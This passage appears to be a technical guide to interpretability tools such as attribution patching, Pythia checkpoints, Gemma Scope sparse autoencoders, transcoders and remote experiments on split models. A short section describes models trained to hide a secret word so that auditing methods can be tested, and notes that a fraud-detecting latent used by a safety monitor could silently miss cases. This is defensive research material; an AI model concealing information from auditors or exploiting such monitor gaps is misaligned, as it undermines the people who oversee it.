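Finer searches take many more runs. For one pair of prompts, patching each head of GPT-2 Small at each of the 15 positions takes 2,160 runs, and patching each MLP neuron at each position takes over 550,000. Large models need far more. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculated in *AtP* that DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt.

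Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. It relies on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the logit difference would change if the researcher nudged each number in an activation. One backward pass, the calculation that networks normally use for training, gives the gradient for every activation in the model. For an activation a, the estimate is

change in logit difference ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · g,

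where g is the gradient in the corrupted run, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose an activation has just two entries, which differ between the runs by 2 and −1, and their gradients are 0.5 and 0.3. The estimated change is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7 logits. (These numbers are also invented.)

The researcher needs two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass, however many activations there are. Nanda estimated that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position in GPT2-XL on a 100-token prompt. He admitted that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would patch selectively, for example by testing whole layers first and splitting up only the important ones. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied attribution patching to the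 connections between components and reported better results than earlier automated methods.

The estimate assumes that the effect of a patch grows in proportion to the size of the change, which can easily be false when the change is large. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 Small, it worked well for the outputs of attention heads and badly for the whole residual stream. The theorist therefore shouldn't use it to replace the 180 runs, which patch the residual stream and are few enough to do in full.

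Kramár and colleagues identified two ways attribution patching can miss important components. One occurs when attention is already close to its maximum. If a head gives 99.9% of its attention to one token and a patch would reduce this to 50%, the gradient would predict a fall of less than one percentage point, because the softmax curve is nearly flat at 99.9%. They fixed this by recalculating the attention exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

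The other problem is cancellation. If a component directly adds 1.0 to the logit difference but also causes later components to subtract 0.9, its true effect is 0.1. An approximation that overstates the subtraction by 10% gives 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To reduce this risk, Kramár and colleagues repeated the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaged the absolute values of the estimates.

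Attribution patching also produces errors in the theorist's own task. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared its estimates with real patching on GPT-2 Small. For the five most important heads, the average error was about 18% of the full range of effects. Attribution patching still found 95% of the 20 heads that real patching ranked highest, which is good for a method that takes so little compute, but it ranked one head 27th that should have been 7th. Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch, which would make fixes at the patched component incomplete.

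One proposed correction accounts for the curvature of the whole network and requires one more backward pass per component. On GPT-2 Small, it reduced the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the patch into five steps reduced it to 3%. On Pythia-410M, the one-step version raised the error from 22% to 47%, so the correction also needs checking.

As a precaution, researchers usually treat attribution patching as a filter. Kramár and colleagues rank components by the estimate, then run activation patching on the top ones. This catches components that only seemed important, but a component wrongly ranked near the bottom may never be tested. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large any missed effects could be.

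### Choosing the corruption

A library will patch any two prompts the researcher gives it, but the choice of prompts determines what the result means. Heimersheim and Nanda list several corruptions for this type of sentence. Adapted to the theorist's example, they include:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching traces |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is the indirect object, and whether it comes first or second in the sentence |
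| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the indirect object, but not its position, because it still comes first |
| Mary and John … Alice | How the model handles the fact that a name is repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the components that matter for the task |

The theorist's corruption is the first in the table. Zhang and Nanda used it to patch whole heads in GPT-2 Small, but found only one of the three name movers and called their list of heads "far from complete". When they changed the first two names instead, they found all three with almost every version of the method. A theorist who tried only the first corruption in the table could easily conclude that most name movers don't matter.

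Researchers can also add random noise to the vectors that represent the name. This doesn't require a second sentence, but it gives the model an input unlike anything in its training. On ordinary prompts, the name movers gave the indirect object 58% of their attention on average. With noise, they gave the two names 26% and 21%. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words with similar ones whenever possible, since the model then still processes a normal sentence.

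### Choosing the metric

The logit difference can make a damaging patch look like a partial success. In the earlier example, suppose a patch damages the model so badly that it no longer prefers either name. The logit difference becomes 0, and the recovery is (0 + 2.5) / 6, or about 0.42, although the patch has restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

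Probability has its own problems, though it seems more natural. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the original answer had an average probability of only 3%, so no patch could lower that average by more than 3 points. They found both heads that work against the right answer when they used the logit difference, but only one when they used probability.

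Even the model's success rate depends on how it is measured. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of sentences, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives an accuracy of about 80%. The second figure is probably lower because an answer counts as wrong when the model's top prediction is some other word, such as "the" or "them". Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics, since this takes little extra work once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most when the results differ.

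### Choosing the direction

The theorist copied clean activations into the corrupted run, which tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether an activation is necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a simple example that the two tests can disagree. Suppose the answer depends on components A and B, and the researcher patches only A:

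| How the components work | Clean activation into corrupted run | Corrupted activation into clean run |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still wrong | The answer breaks |
| Either A or B is enough | The answer returns | No effect, because B still works |

A patch with no effect is therefore easy to misread. When the output depends on both components, patching A alone into the corrupted run does nothing, even though A holds half of the relevant information. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the method for non-experts, says that an unchanged output means the relevant information was somewhere else, which is wrong in this case. Running the sweep in both directions would reveal A's role and would take another 180 runs.

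### Deciding what counts as an explanation

These sweeps are good for generating hypotheses. To test a finished explanation, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend corrupting everything outside the proposed circuit at once, on a wide range of prompts, and checking whether the model still gives the right answer.

Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test, replacing the activations outside their circuit with averages from sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. But a simpler circuit, without the heads that lower the correct answer's logit and some others, came even closer to the full model. So a high score can't show that a circuit contains everything the model uses.

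One reason is that GPT-2 Small has spare parts. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit and devised a stricter test of completeness. If C is the circuit, M the whole model and F the average logit difference, then

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every group of heads K in the circuit. In other words, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the model should do the same damage. The circuit passed when they removed random groups or whole classes of heads. When they searched deliberately for a bad case, they found groups for which the gap reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. By their own test, the circuit was incomplete.

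Heimersheim and Nanda later noted that circuits are hard to judge when some heads oppose the right answer, because a circuit that omits those heads can seem to recover the full performance with only half of the helpful heads. They called this an unsolved problem. Nanda mainly criticized the study for being too specific. It covered only one type of simple sentence, and the same heads could do something entirely different in other text.

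Wang and colleagues had already tried repeating the other name as well, by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John hands over the milk. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. The circuit had given them reason to expect that repeating the name would confuse the model, but they couldn't fully explain what the heads did with the new sentence.

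## Downloading models, checkpoints and sparse autoencoders instead of training them

Activation patching showed which attention heads GPT-2 Small uses to choose "Mary", but it can't show when they developed those roles during training, because OpenAI published only the finished model. To watch the circuit form, the theorist would have to train a similar model from scratch and save copies along the way, which takes GPUs, a lot of text and someone to restart the run when it crashes.

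### Checkpoints

The theorist can instead download those copies from Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints, or saved copies of the parameters, for each. The first checkpoint is the untrained network, the next ten come after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 training steps, and the rest come every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. EleutherAI trained models of different sizes on the same text in the same order, so a researcher who finds a sudden change in a model can look up the text used just before it.

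Loading a checkpoint takes one extra argument, such as `revision="step3000"` in Hugging Face's library. Pythia-160M has 12 layers, like GPT-2 Small. If the sentence is again 15 tokens long, repeating the 180-run sweep at all 154 checkpoints would take 27,720 runs. It makes more sense to start with ten checkpoints and add more between those where the results change.

Recovery scores are unreliable at early checkpoints, where the model hasn't learned the task. Such a model gives nearly the same logit difference on the clean and corrupted prompts, and the recovery score divides by the gap between the two. If the gap is 0.02, a meaningless fluctuation of 0.01 becomes a recovery of 50%. The theorist should plot both logit differences first and patch only the checkpoints that can do the task.

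Storage can also be a limit, since the 154 checkpoints of the largest Pythia model take up about 3.7 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A more basic limit is that checkpoints record what happened in one training run. They can show that name movers appear soon after some other head. To find out whether name movers depend on that head, or on a certain kind of text, someone has to train a model without that head or text.

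Pythia models are weak by current standards. The Allen Institute for AI has continued the approach with its OLMo models, publishing their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, comes in 7 and 32 billion parameter versions. Its checkpoints extend into the later training that turns a text predictor into a chat or reasoning model, so researchers can also study how behaviours like refusing requests develop.

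### Models with planted behaviours

Auditing methods are supposed to uncover behaviour that a model's developer doesn't know about. On an ordinary model, nobody can check whether their findings are correct. Some researchers have therefore trained models with a known secret and released them. One set of Gemma 2 models, for example, gives hints about a secret word but won't reveal it. Other researchers can test a method by checking whether it finds the word. Google DeepMind lists identifying a model's secrets among the research that its first collection of sparse autoencoders made possible.

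With these models, the theorist doesn't have to build a training set, fine-tune a model or confirm that it learned the behaviour. But a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues reported in 2025 that narrow fine-tuning leaves clearly readable traces in a model's activations. A method that finds the secret word might be detecting those traces, and could fail on a model that developed an unwanted behaviour gradually during ordinary training.

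### How a sparse autoencoder works

An activation in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B is a list of 2,304 numbers, and a single entry rarely means anything by itself, which is why researchers turn to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Google DeepMind's releases, Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, use a type called JumpReLU. Given an activation x, it computes

f = JumpReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

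The first line, the encoder, multiplies x by a matrix and adds a vector to produce one number for each latent. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above that latent's threshold θ, and otherwise sets it to zero. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as a sum of directions. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, and the entries of f determine how much of each direction goes into the sum. The result, x̂, should be close to x.

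Training adjusts the matrices, vectors and thresholds to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second, ‖f‖₀ is the number of active (nonzero) latents, and λ is the penalty for each one.

Suppose an activation has only two entries, 3 and 0.4, and the SAE has one latent for each. (Real SAEs have many more latents than entries.) If both latents are active, the error is 0 and the loss is 2λ. If the second latent's threshold is 0.5, that latent stays at zero, the error is 0.4² = 0.16, and the loss is 0.16 + λ. When λ is 0.1, the loss is lower with both latents active (0.20 against 0.26). When λ is 0.3, it is lower with only the first active (0.46 against 0.60). Every SAE trades accuracy against sparsity, and a larger λ favors sparsity.

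Counting active latents makes thresholds hard to train, because a slight change to a threshold usually leaves the count the same. The gradient is then zero and doesn't indicate which way to move the threshold. *Gemma Scope* uses an approximation that treats the step at the threshold as a steep slope. An older design penalises the size of the latents' values instead of counting them, and another design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the largest values for every token.

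A finished SAE is described by its width and its L0. The width is the number of latents in the dictionary, and the L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. With a width of 262,144 and an L0 of 50, about one latent in 5,200 is active on each token, on average.

### What the Gemma Scope releases contain

The main release of the first Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different L0s separately. They cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and three layers of the 27B model. In each layer of the two smaller models, DeepMind trained SAEs on the attention head outputs, the MLP output and the residual stream. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. *Gemma Scope* reports that the work, including the 27B model and the longest runs, took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations.

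Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, has SAEs for the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 at 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind trained over a trillion parameters for it, far more than the Gemma 3 models themselves contain. For most layers, researchers can choose between widths of 16,000 and 262,000. Four depths in each model have more options, with widths of up to a million for the residual stream.

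Google DeepMind gave the chat models more attention than in the first release. It continued training each base model's SAEs on conversations in which the corresponding chat model wrote the responses. It also added a penalty on latents that are active too often. According to Google DeepMind's technical paper, an aggressive version of this penalty removed every latent that fires on more than 10% of tokens. Such latents are hard to interpret, and researchers would otherwise encounter them often.

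Other companies and research groups have also published SAE collections. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba, provides 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen models and covers every layer, though only the residual stream. A separate release, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), adds attention and MLP outputs for the chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B and 4B. GPT-2 Small has several sets, including one by OpenAI.

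### From an email to a latent

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Gemma 3 4B recognises a fraudulent email internally, regardless of its reply. SAELens, a free library from the non-profit Decode Research, can download a sparse autoencoder (SAE), attach it to the model and remove it. The example in the SAELens *Usage Guide* loads the SAE `layer_17_width_16k_l0_medium` from the Gemma Scope 2 release `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-res`. TransformerLens 3 loads the model. The researcher can also collect activations with nnsight or ordinary PyTorch hooks and pass them to the SAE's `encode()` function.

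The researcher then has to choose a layer, width and L0. For work on particular behaviours, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the residual stream at one of the four selected depths, with a width of 262,000 and a "medium" L0 of 30 to 60. The model card, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, suggests a width of 64,000 or 256,000. (The 256,000 and 262,000 figures both refer to a width of 262,144.) These are sensible starting points, but a researcher who is still getting the code to work may prefer the 16,000-wide version, which downloads faster.

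Even official instructions need checking. The model card's sample code uses layer 12, but the technical paper lists the selected layers for this model as 9, 17, 22 and 29. Layer 12 is on the list for the 270-million-parameter model, which the card mentions by mistake elsewhere, so the text was probably copied from that model's card. This sort of error stops the program, but misunderstanding the word "canonical" in the names of SAEs from the first Gemma Scope is harder to notice. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* defines it as the version with an L0 closest to 100. A researcher who compares a canonical SAE with a medium one from the second release is therefore also comparing different levels of sparsity.

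With the SAE in place, the researcher runs a fraudulent email and a similar honest one through the model, and lists the latents that are active on the first but not the second. Each latent has only a number, such as 23266, so the researcher then has to find out what it responds to. Neuronpedia, a website from the same organisation as SAELens, has a page for each latent, with texts that activate it and usually a short description written by a language model. In January 2026 the site had pages for more than 64 million latents in the ten Gemma 3 models (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). The researcher can also search the descriptions for "fraud", or enter a text and see which latents it activates.

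If a model is on Neuronpedia, a theorist can open web pages that are already prepared. Preparing such pages was one of the problems Anthropic wanted to hire engineers for in 2024, so this is one of the clearest cases of full substitution.

The description is only a hypothesis about the latent. DeepMind found a latent that seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails, but a latent with that description might instead respond to requests for money or to urgent language. The researcher should test it on honest emails that ask for money or sound urgent. A latent can also be active without affecting the reply, so the final step is to intervene on the latent and see whether the reply changes.

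### Testing the latent

SAELens can set a latent to zero while the model runs. If the researcher simply replaces x with the SAE's reconstruction and zeroes a latent, though, two things change at once, because the reconstruction was never perfect. The error term solves this. SAELens calculates what the reconstruction missed, ε = x − x̂, and adds it back. If latent i has the value fᵢ and the direction dᵢ, setting it to zero gives

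(x̂ − fᵢdᵢ) + ε = x − fᵢdᵢ.

The model receives its original activation minus the contribution of that one latent, so any change in the output comes from removing it. The researcher might ask the model whether the email is honest and measure the logit difference between "No" and "Yes". A useful control is to remove an unrelated latent with a similar value, since removing any large vector from the residual stream can disturb a model.

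The SAE also has to receive the kind of activations it was trained on. Most SAEs were trained on a model's raw activations, so SAELens warns that the default weight processing in the older TransformerLens loading system may break an SAE. Researchers using that system should load the model with `from_pretrained_no_processing`. Those using the newer system, which Gemma 3 needs, should leave compatibility mode off.

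### The size of a free download

The weights cost nothing, but they have to fit on a GPU. An SAE's encoder has one number for each pair of an activation entry and a latent, and so does its decoder. Its size is therefore about 2 × model width × dictionary width. Gemma 3 27B has a model width of 5,376, so an SAE with 262,144 latents has

2 × 5,376 × 262,144 ≈ 2.8 billion parameters.

That is larger than many of the language models that theorists study. *Gemma Scope* found that storing the numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, which halves the memory, made a negligible difference. The figures below assume 16 bits and don't include the language model, which takes another 54 gigabytes for Gemma 3 27B.

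| Download | Parameters | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, one SAE, 16,384 latents | 75 million | 0.15 GB |
| Gemma 3 4B, one SAE, 262,144 latents | 1.3 billion | 2.7 GB |
| Gemma 3 27B, one SAE, 262,144 latents | 2.8 billion | 5.6 GB |
| Gemma 3 27B, one SAE, 1,048,576 latents | 11.3 billion | 23 GB |
| Gemma 3 27B, one SAE for each of 62 layers, 262,144 latents | 175 billion | 350 GB |

A researcher with one ordinary GPU can study the email example in Gemma 3 4B. But loading a wide SAE for every layer of the largest model takes several high-end GPUs, so the researcher has to split the program across devices, which was one of the engineer's jobs.

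### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes an activation at one place in the model. It doesn't show how the model got from one set of latents to the next. For this, researchers use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but have a different target. A transcoder takes the input to a layer's MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output, again through a small number of active latents:

y ≈ W_dec f + b_dec + W_skip x.

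The optional last term does the part of the MLP's computation that is a plain matrix multiplication, so the latents only need to account for the rest. Google DeepMind found that the term always helped and recommends the versions that include it.

Replacing the MLPs with transcoders makes it possible to calculate how latents affect one another. An early latent with value f adds f times its direction d to the residual stream. A later latent takes the dot product of the residual stream with its encoder row e. If the attention patterns and normalisation stay fixed, the early latent's direct contribution along the residual stream is f × (e · d). If f is 4 and e · d is 0.5, the early latent adds 2 to the later latent's input. Attention heads add further terms by carrying information between tokens, and these are also linear as long as the attention patterns don't change.

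circuit-tracer, the free library that Anthropic released in 2025, does this calculation for the latents that are active on a prompt. The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents and the possible next tokens, and its arrows show the direct contributions. The full graph is far too large to read, so the library removes nodes that have little influence on the prediction. DeepMind tried the method on Gemma 3 1B with the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", where the model has to complete the abbreviation.

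At first, circuit-tracer worked with only a few models. Chanin and colleagues announced in January 2026 that version 0.3.1 could run on nnsight, which lets it work with any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library once the user writes a short mapping of the model's component names. The user also needs a transcoder for every layer, which is harder to get. Gemma Scope 2 provides these, and for large models Google DeepMind suggests a width of 16,000 because the resources needed for tracing rise so quickly. For the 27B model, that width reduces the size of the 62 transcoders from 350 gigabytes to about 22.

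A cross-layer transcoder makes graphs easier to read. Its latents read from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones, so a concept that persists through the model needs only one node. It also needs a much larger decoder. In a 26-layer model such as Gemma 3 1B, it has 351 pairs of reading and writing layers, compared with 26 for ordinary transcoders. DeepMind released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

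Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so they don't explain why the name movers attended to "Mary" in the theorist's sentence about Mary and John. In the account by Wang and colleagues, steering that attention is the main thing the circuit does. A researcher who replaced the patching experiments with a standard attribution graph could therefore miss the S-inhibition heads altogether. Neuronpedia announced circuit tracing with attention in April 2026, so later tools may remove this limit of the basic method.

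Graphs also describe the transcoders, which only approximate the MLPs. Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce appears in the graph as error nodes with no interpretation. An arrow between two latents is therefore a prediction about the original model, and the researcher should test it by changing the first latent in that model and measuring the effect on the second.

### Reconstruction error

The simplest measure of an SAE's quality is the fraction of variance unexplained, which divides its average squared error by the error of always guessing the average activation. A value of 0.1 means the SAE misses 10% of the variance. Researchers also replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. The two measures can give different results. In *Gemma Scope*, SAEs for the residual stream missed about as much variance as those for attention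 and MLP outputs, but worsened the model's predictions more, probably because all later layers depend on the residual stream.

A common way to report the damage is the share of loss recovered:

(loss with SAE − loss with zeros) / (original loss − loss with zeros).

Scoring an SAE relative to a zeroed activation can make it look better than it is. Suppose the model's loss is 3.0 normally, 10.0 when zeros replace the activation, and 3.2 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces it. The SAE scores 6.8 / 7.0, or 97%, mostly because filling a layer with zeros is so destructive. But an increase of 0.2 in loss makes a language model substantially less capable.

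Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar problem with variance. In many models, a few tokens have enormous activations that all lie along nearly the same direction, and this one direction can account for over 99% of the variance. An SAE that reproduces it accurately gets a very good score even if it does badly on everything else. If the direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE gets it exactly right, then

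error on the rest = total error / (1 − w).

When the main direction holds 99% of the variance, a reported error of 0.3% corresponds to a 30% error on the remaining variance, which probably carries most of the meaning. The researchers' own SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction.

The ratio of the typical error outside the main direction to the total figure varies a lot among the released SAEs. It is 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, close to 1 for the first Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and 98.8 for Qwen-Scope. The Qwen-Scope ratio falls to about 1.03 without the most extreme activations, which Alibaba also left out of training. A user who forgets to exclude them would get misleading scores for a reasonable SAE.

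Many researchers rank latents by how much the model's performance drops when each one is removed, then study the top of the list. This can lead them to the wrong latents. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting point. Of the 50 most important latents in one SAE, an average of 47 had no counterpart in another, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. Each SAE had built the dominant direction in the model's activations from a different set of latents, so which latents ranked as most important depended largely on the random starting point.

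The two Gemma 2 models didn't have this problem, and about nine in ten of their top latents recurred. For affected models, Delisle and Tan suggest excluding from the ranking any latent whose squared cosine with the main direction is at least 0.01. This removes at most 4% of latents and needs no retraining. Their SAEs were small and trained only on Wikipedia text, so the exact percentages may not apply to large releases. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs with different random seeds for one combination of width and L0 at the selected layers, so a researcher who finds an interesting latent can check whether it recurs in another copy.

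### Feature absorption

Rewarding sparsity can also make a latent miss some of the inputs it appears to represent, a problem called feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one latent for mammals and another for pigs. A text about pigs should activate both, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If the SAE instead adds the mammal direction to the pig latent, that latent alone can represent both features, and the penalty falls to λ. The mammal latent then activates on dogs and horses but not on pigs.

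*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent for words that start with S. It might be active on 95% of such words and fail on an arbitrary 5% because more specific latents have absorbed them. Someone who looked on Neuronpedia at the examples that activate it most strongly would see only words that start with S and have no reason to suspect the gaps. A safety monitor that relied on a fraud latent could miss important cases of fraud in the same way.

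*A is for Absorption* (2024) found that, in the first Gemma Scope, absorption was more common in wider or sparser SAEs. It also found that some concepts were split across several latents. One latent was enough to recognise words starting with N, but recognising words starting with L worked much better with two. Removing a single latent may therefore have little effect on the model even when the concept is essential.

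Gemma Scope 2 reduces absorption through Matryoshka training, which makes DeepMind's advice to use wide, fairly sparse SAEs less odd than it would otherwise be. This training requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the rest. General concepts like "mammal" tend to end up in that first part, where the SAE can't use a separate pig latent in their place. Absorption can still occur, so a researcher should test a latent on cases where it ought to activate, including specific and unusual ones.

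### What SAEBench measured

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because researchers mostly judged new SAE designs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity (L0). They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types and scored them on eight measures. In one, a language model describes a latent and then predicts which texts activate it. Sparse probing checks whether one latent, or a handful, can identify a concept such as the sentiment of a text. RAVEL tests whether changing latents can make the model answer that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

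SAEs that were better at reconstruction didn't reliably do better on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse at reconstruction but did best on absorption, sparse probing and separating related concepts, and their lead grew with width. This supports DeepMind's choice to use them in Gemma Scope 2.

David Chanin, one of SAEBench's creators, later found serious faults in the benchmark. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), he scored the same Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds. One measure, targeted probe perturbation, removes the latents tied to one concept and checks that the model's information about other concepts survives. With 50 latents removed, the SAE's average score was 0.094, but two SAEs' scores would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful. With 500 removed, the score fell as training continued, as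 if an untrained SAE were better. A related measure, spurious correlation removal, had the same fault. Chanin concluded that nobody should use either measure to judge SAEs.

Matryoshka SAEs had done well on these two measures, but the evidence for their advantage also includes results on absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL. Chanin did not audit absorption because it diagnoses a specific fault. The most reliable measure he tested was a version of sparse probing expanded from five datasets to 113.

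For someone choosing a download, the audit has a practical consequence. When Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs, only seven of 34 scores could tell them apart with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. On many of the others, the winner changed with the random seed used in training. So the benchmark can warn a researcher off a bad SAE, but a small lead on its website is no reason to prefer one good SAE over another. Testing two or three candidates on the actual concept, such as fraud, is probably more informative. (Whether an SAE is the right tool at all is a separate question, since simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's own tasks.)

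### When a researcher must train an SAE

A downloaded SAE works only for the model and location it was trained on. Researchers most often train their own because no release covers their model, which may be new or one they built themselves. A researcher who wants to see how latents develop during training, for example across the Pythia checkpoints, also needs an SAE for each checkpoint, because SAEs for the finished model may not suit the early ones.

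It is less clear how well SAEs trained on a base model work on its fine-tuned versions. *Gemma Scope* tested SAEs from the base version of Gemma 2 9B on its chat version, and the model's predictions suffered almost as little as with SAEs made for the chat version. The comparison was less favorable for error in the activations themselves. One explanation is that chat training mostly reuses existing concepts and adds a few new ones that have little effect on next-word predictions. If so, a base SAE would be fine for studying grammar or facts but could miss the new concepts that matter for studying refusals. SAEs may also work less well on text unlike their training data. Among the kinds of text that DeepMind tested, the SAEs did worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, probably because they had learned mainly from English.

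A theorist can train an SAE on a small scale. SAELens has a tutorial for it, and Delisle and Tan used only five million activations for each of theirs. For Pythia-160M, that many activations take up about 15 gigabytes at 32 bits per number, which fits on a laptop. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) trained SAEs for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B with another free library, sparsify, using nearly all its default settings and no model-specific tuning.

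Default settings make it easy to start training an SAE, but they don't guarantee a useful one. Those SAEs kept 192 latents active on every token, several times the 30 to 60 that DeepMind recommends for Gemma Scope 2, so a reader has more latents to sort through at each token. Anyone who trains an SAE also has to run the checks that a large release has already been through. At a minimum, they should measure the L0, the error outside the dominant direction and the damage to the model's predictions, and train a second copy with a different seed to see which latents reappear.

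Searching for new releases before starting is worthwhile. The Qwen3-4B SAEs date from January 2026, and by June a public set existed for the chat version of the same model, though not for the 0.6B one.

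## Running experiments on models too large for one machine

Each model parameter usually takes two bytes, so Gemma 3 27B takes 54 gigabytes and still fits on one high-end GPU. A model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 gigabytes, and one with 405 billion takes about 810.

A common high-end GPU, Nvidia's H100, has 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller of those models therefore needs two, the number Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses for Llama-3.3-70B, according to its *Bulletin 598*. The larger one needs 11, but servers usually hold eight, so it has to run across two machines or on newer GPUs with more memory. These figures cover only the parameters. Processing text takes additional memory, as does saving any activations for the experiment.

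Storing parameters less precisely greatly reduces the memory a model needs. A trillion parameters take about 500 gigabytes at half a byte each, compared with 2,000 at two bytes each. But compressing a model changes its activations slightly, so the findings strictly apply only to the compressed version.

### Why a split model needs different hooks

Pipeline parallelism splits a model between layers, for example by putting the first 40 of 80 layers on one machine and the rest on another. Most hooks still work because each layer stays whole, but copying an activation from layer 20 to layer 60 requires sending it between machines.

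Tensor parallelism splits every layer across GPUs, so each GPU holds a slice of every matrix. An ordinary hook can then go wrong without an error message. The experiment that sets neurons 394, 5,490 and 8,929 of one MLP in Llama-3.1-8B to 10 is an example. That MLP has 14,336 neurons. On two GPUs, the first would hold neurons 0 to 7,167 and the second would hold the rest, and each GPU would number its own neurons from 0. A hook running on both would correctly set neuron 394 on the first GPU, but on the second it would set neuron 7,562, which is not part of the experiment. Neither GPU has a neuron that it numbers 8,929, so the program would stop with an error. If the experiment used only the first two neurons, the program would run without an error and also change two wrong neurons on the second GPU.

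Reading activations carries a similar risk. Each GPU's neurons contribute to the MLP's output, and the GPUs add up their contributions before the next step. If one GPU contributes 3 to some entry and the other contributes −1, the true value is 2. A hook that reads before the addition gets 3 or −1, in an array of the right shape. Reading after the addition gives the right value, but once from each GPU.

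Hooks are also harder to use in the fastest programs for running language models, such as vLLM and SGLang. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability research company Goodfire, explains why. These programs join tokens from different requests into one long list to keep the GPUs busy. If three requests have 15, 9 and 20 tokens, the list has 44 rows, and a hook that looks for "the last token" finds only the last token of the third request. The programs also split long prompts into chunks, so one document's activations arrive in several batches.

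They may also record a sequence of GPU operations in advance and replay it. A hook that contains a condition, such as "only for this request", may not work during replay. vLLM makes these recordings at startup unless the user turns them off with `--enforce-eager`, which slows inference.

Goodfire's engineers dealt with these problems when they collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, on eight GPUs. They wanted one layer's residual stream for three billion tokens to train a sparse autoencoder. They modified SGLang to copy each activation to a reserved area of GPU memory, so that the model could keep running while a separate process moved the copy elsewhere. Another process matched each row to its document and position, then wrote it to disk. The team avoided some problems by taking the residual stream after the GPUs had combined their results, and by leaving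 out the recorded sequences, which mainly help when a model is generating text rather than processing existing text.

One eight-GPU machine processed 14,000 tokens a second, so ten machines could do the job in about six hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach would have taken close to a week on the same hardware. The compressed activations came to about 33 terabytes.

### Sending the experiment to NDIF

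A researcher can avoid this work by using a model that somebody else is already running. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) offers this for nnsight experiments. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed it to work as follows:

1. The researcher adds `remote=True` to an experiment. nnsight downloads the model's structure from Hugging Face, without the parameters.
2. nnsight writes the intervention graph as text and sends it to NDIF.
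3. NDIF sends the whole graph to every part of the split model, though each part holds only a slice of the parameters.
4. The model runs with the researcher's edits, and one part gathers the results.
5. The researcher's computer downloads the values marked with `.save()`.

Current versions of nnsight work without a recorded graph, but the researcher's part is the same.

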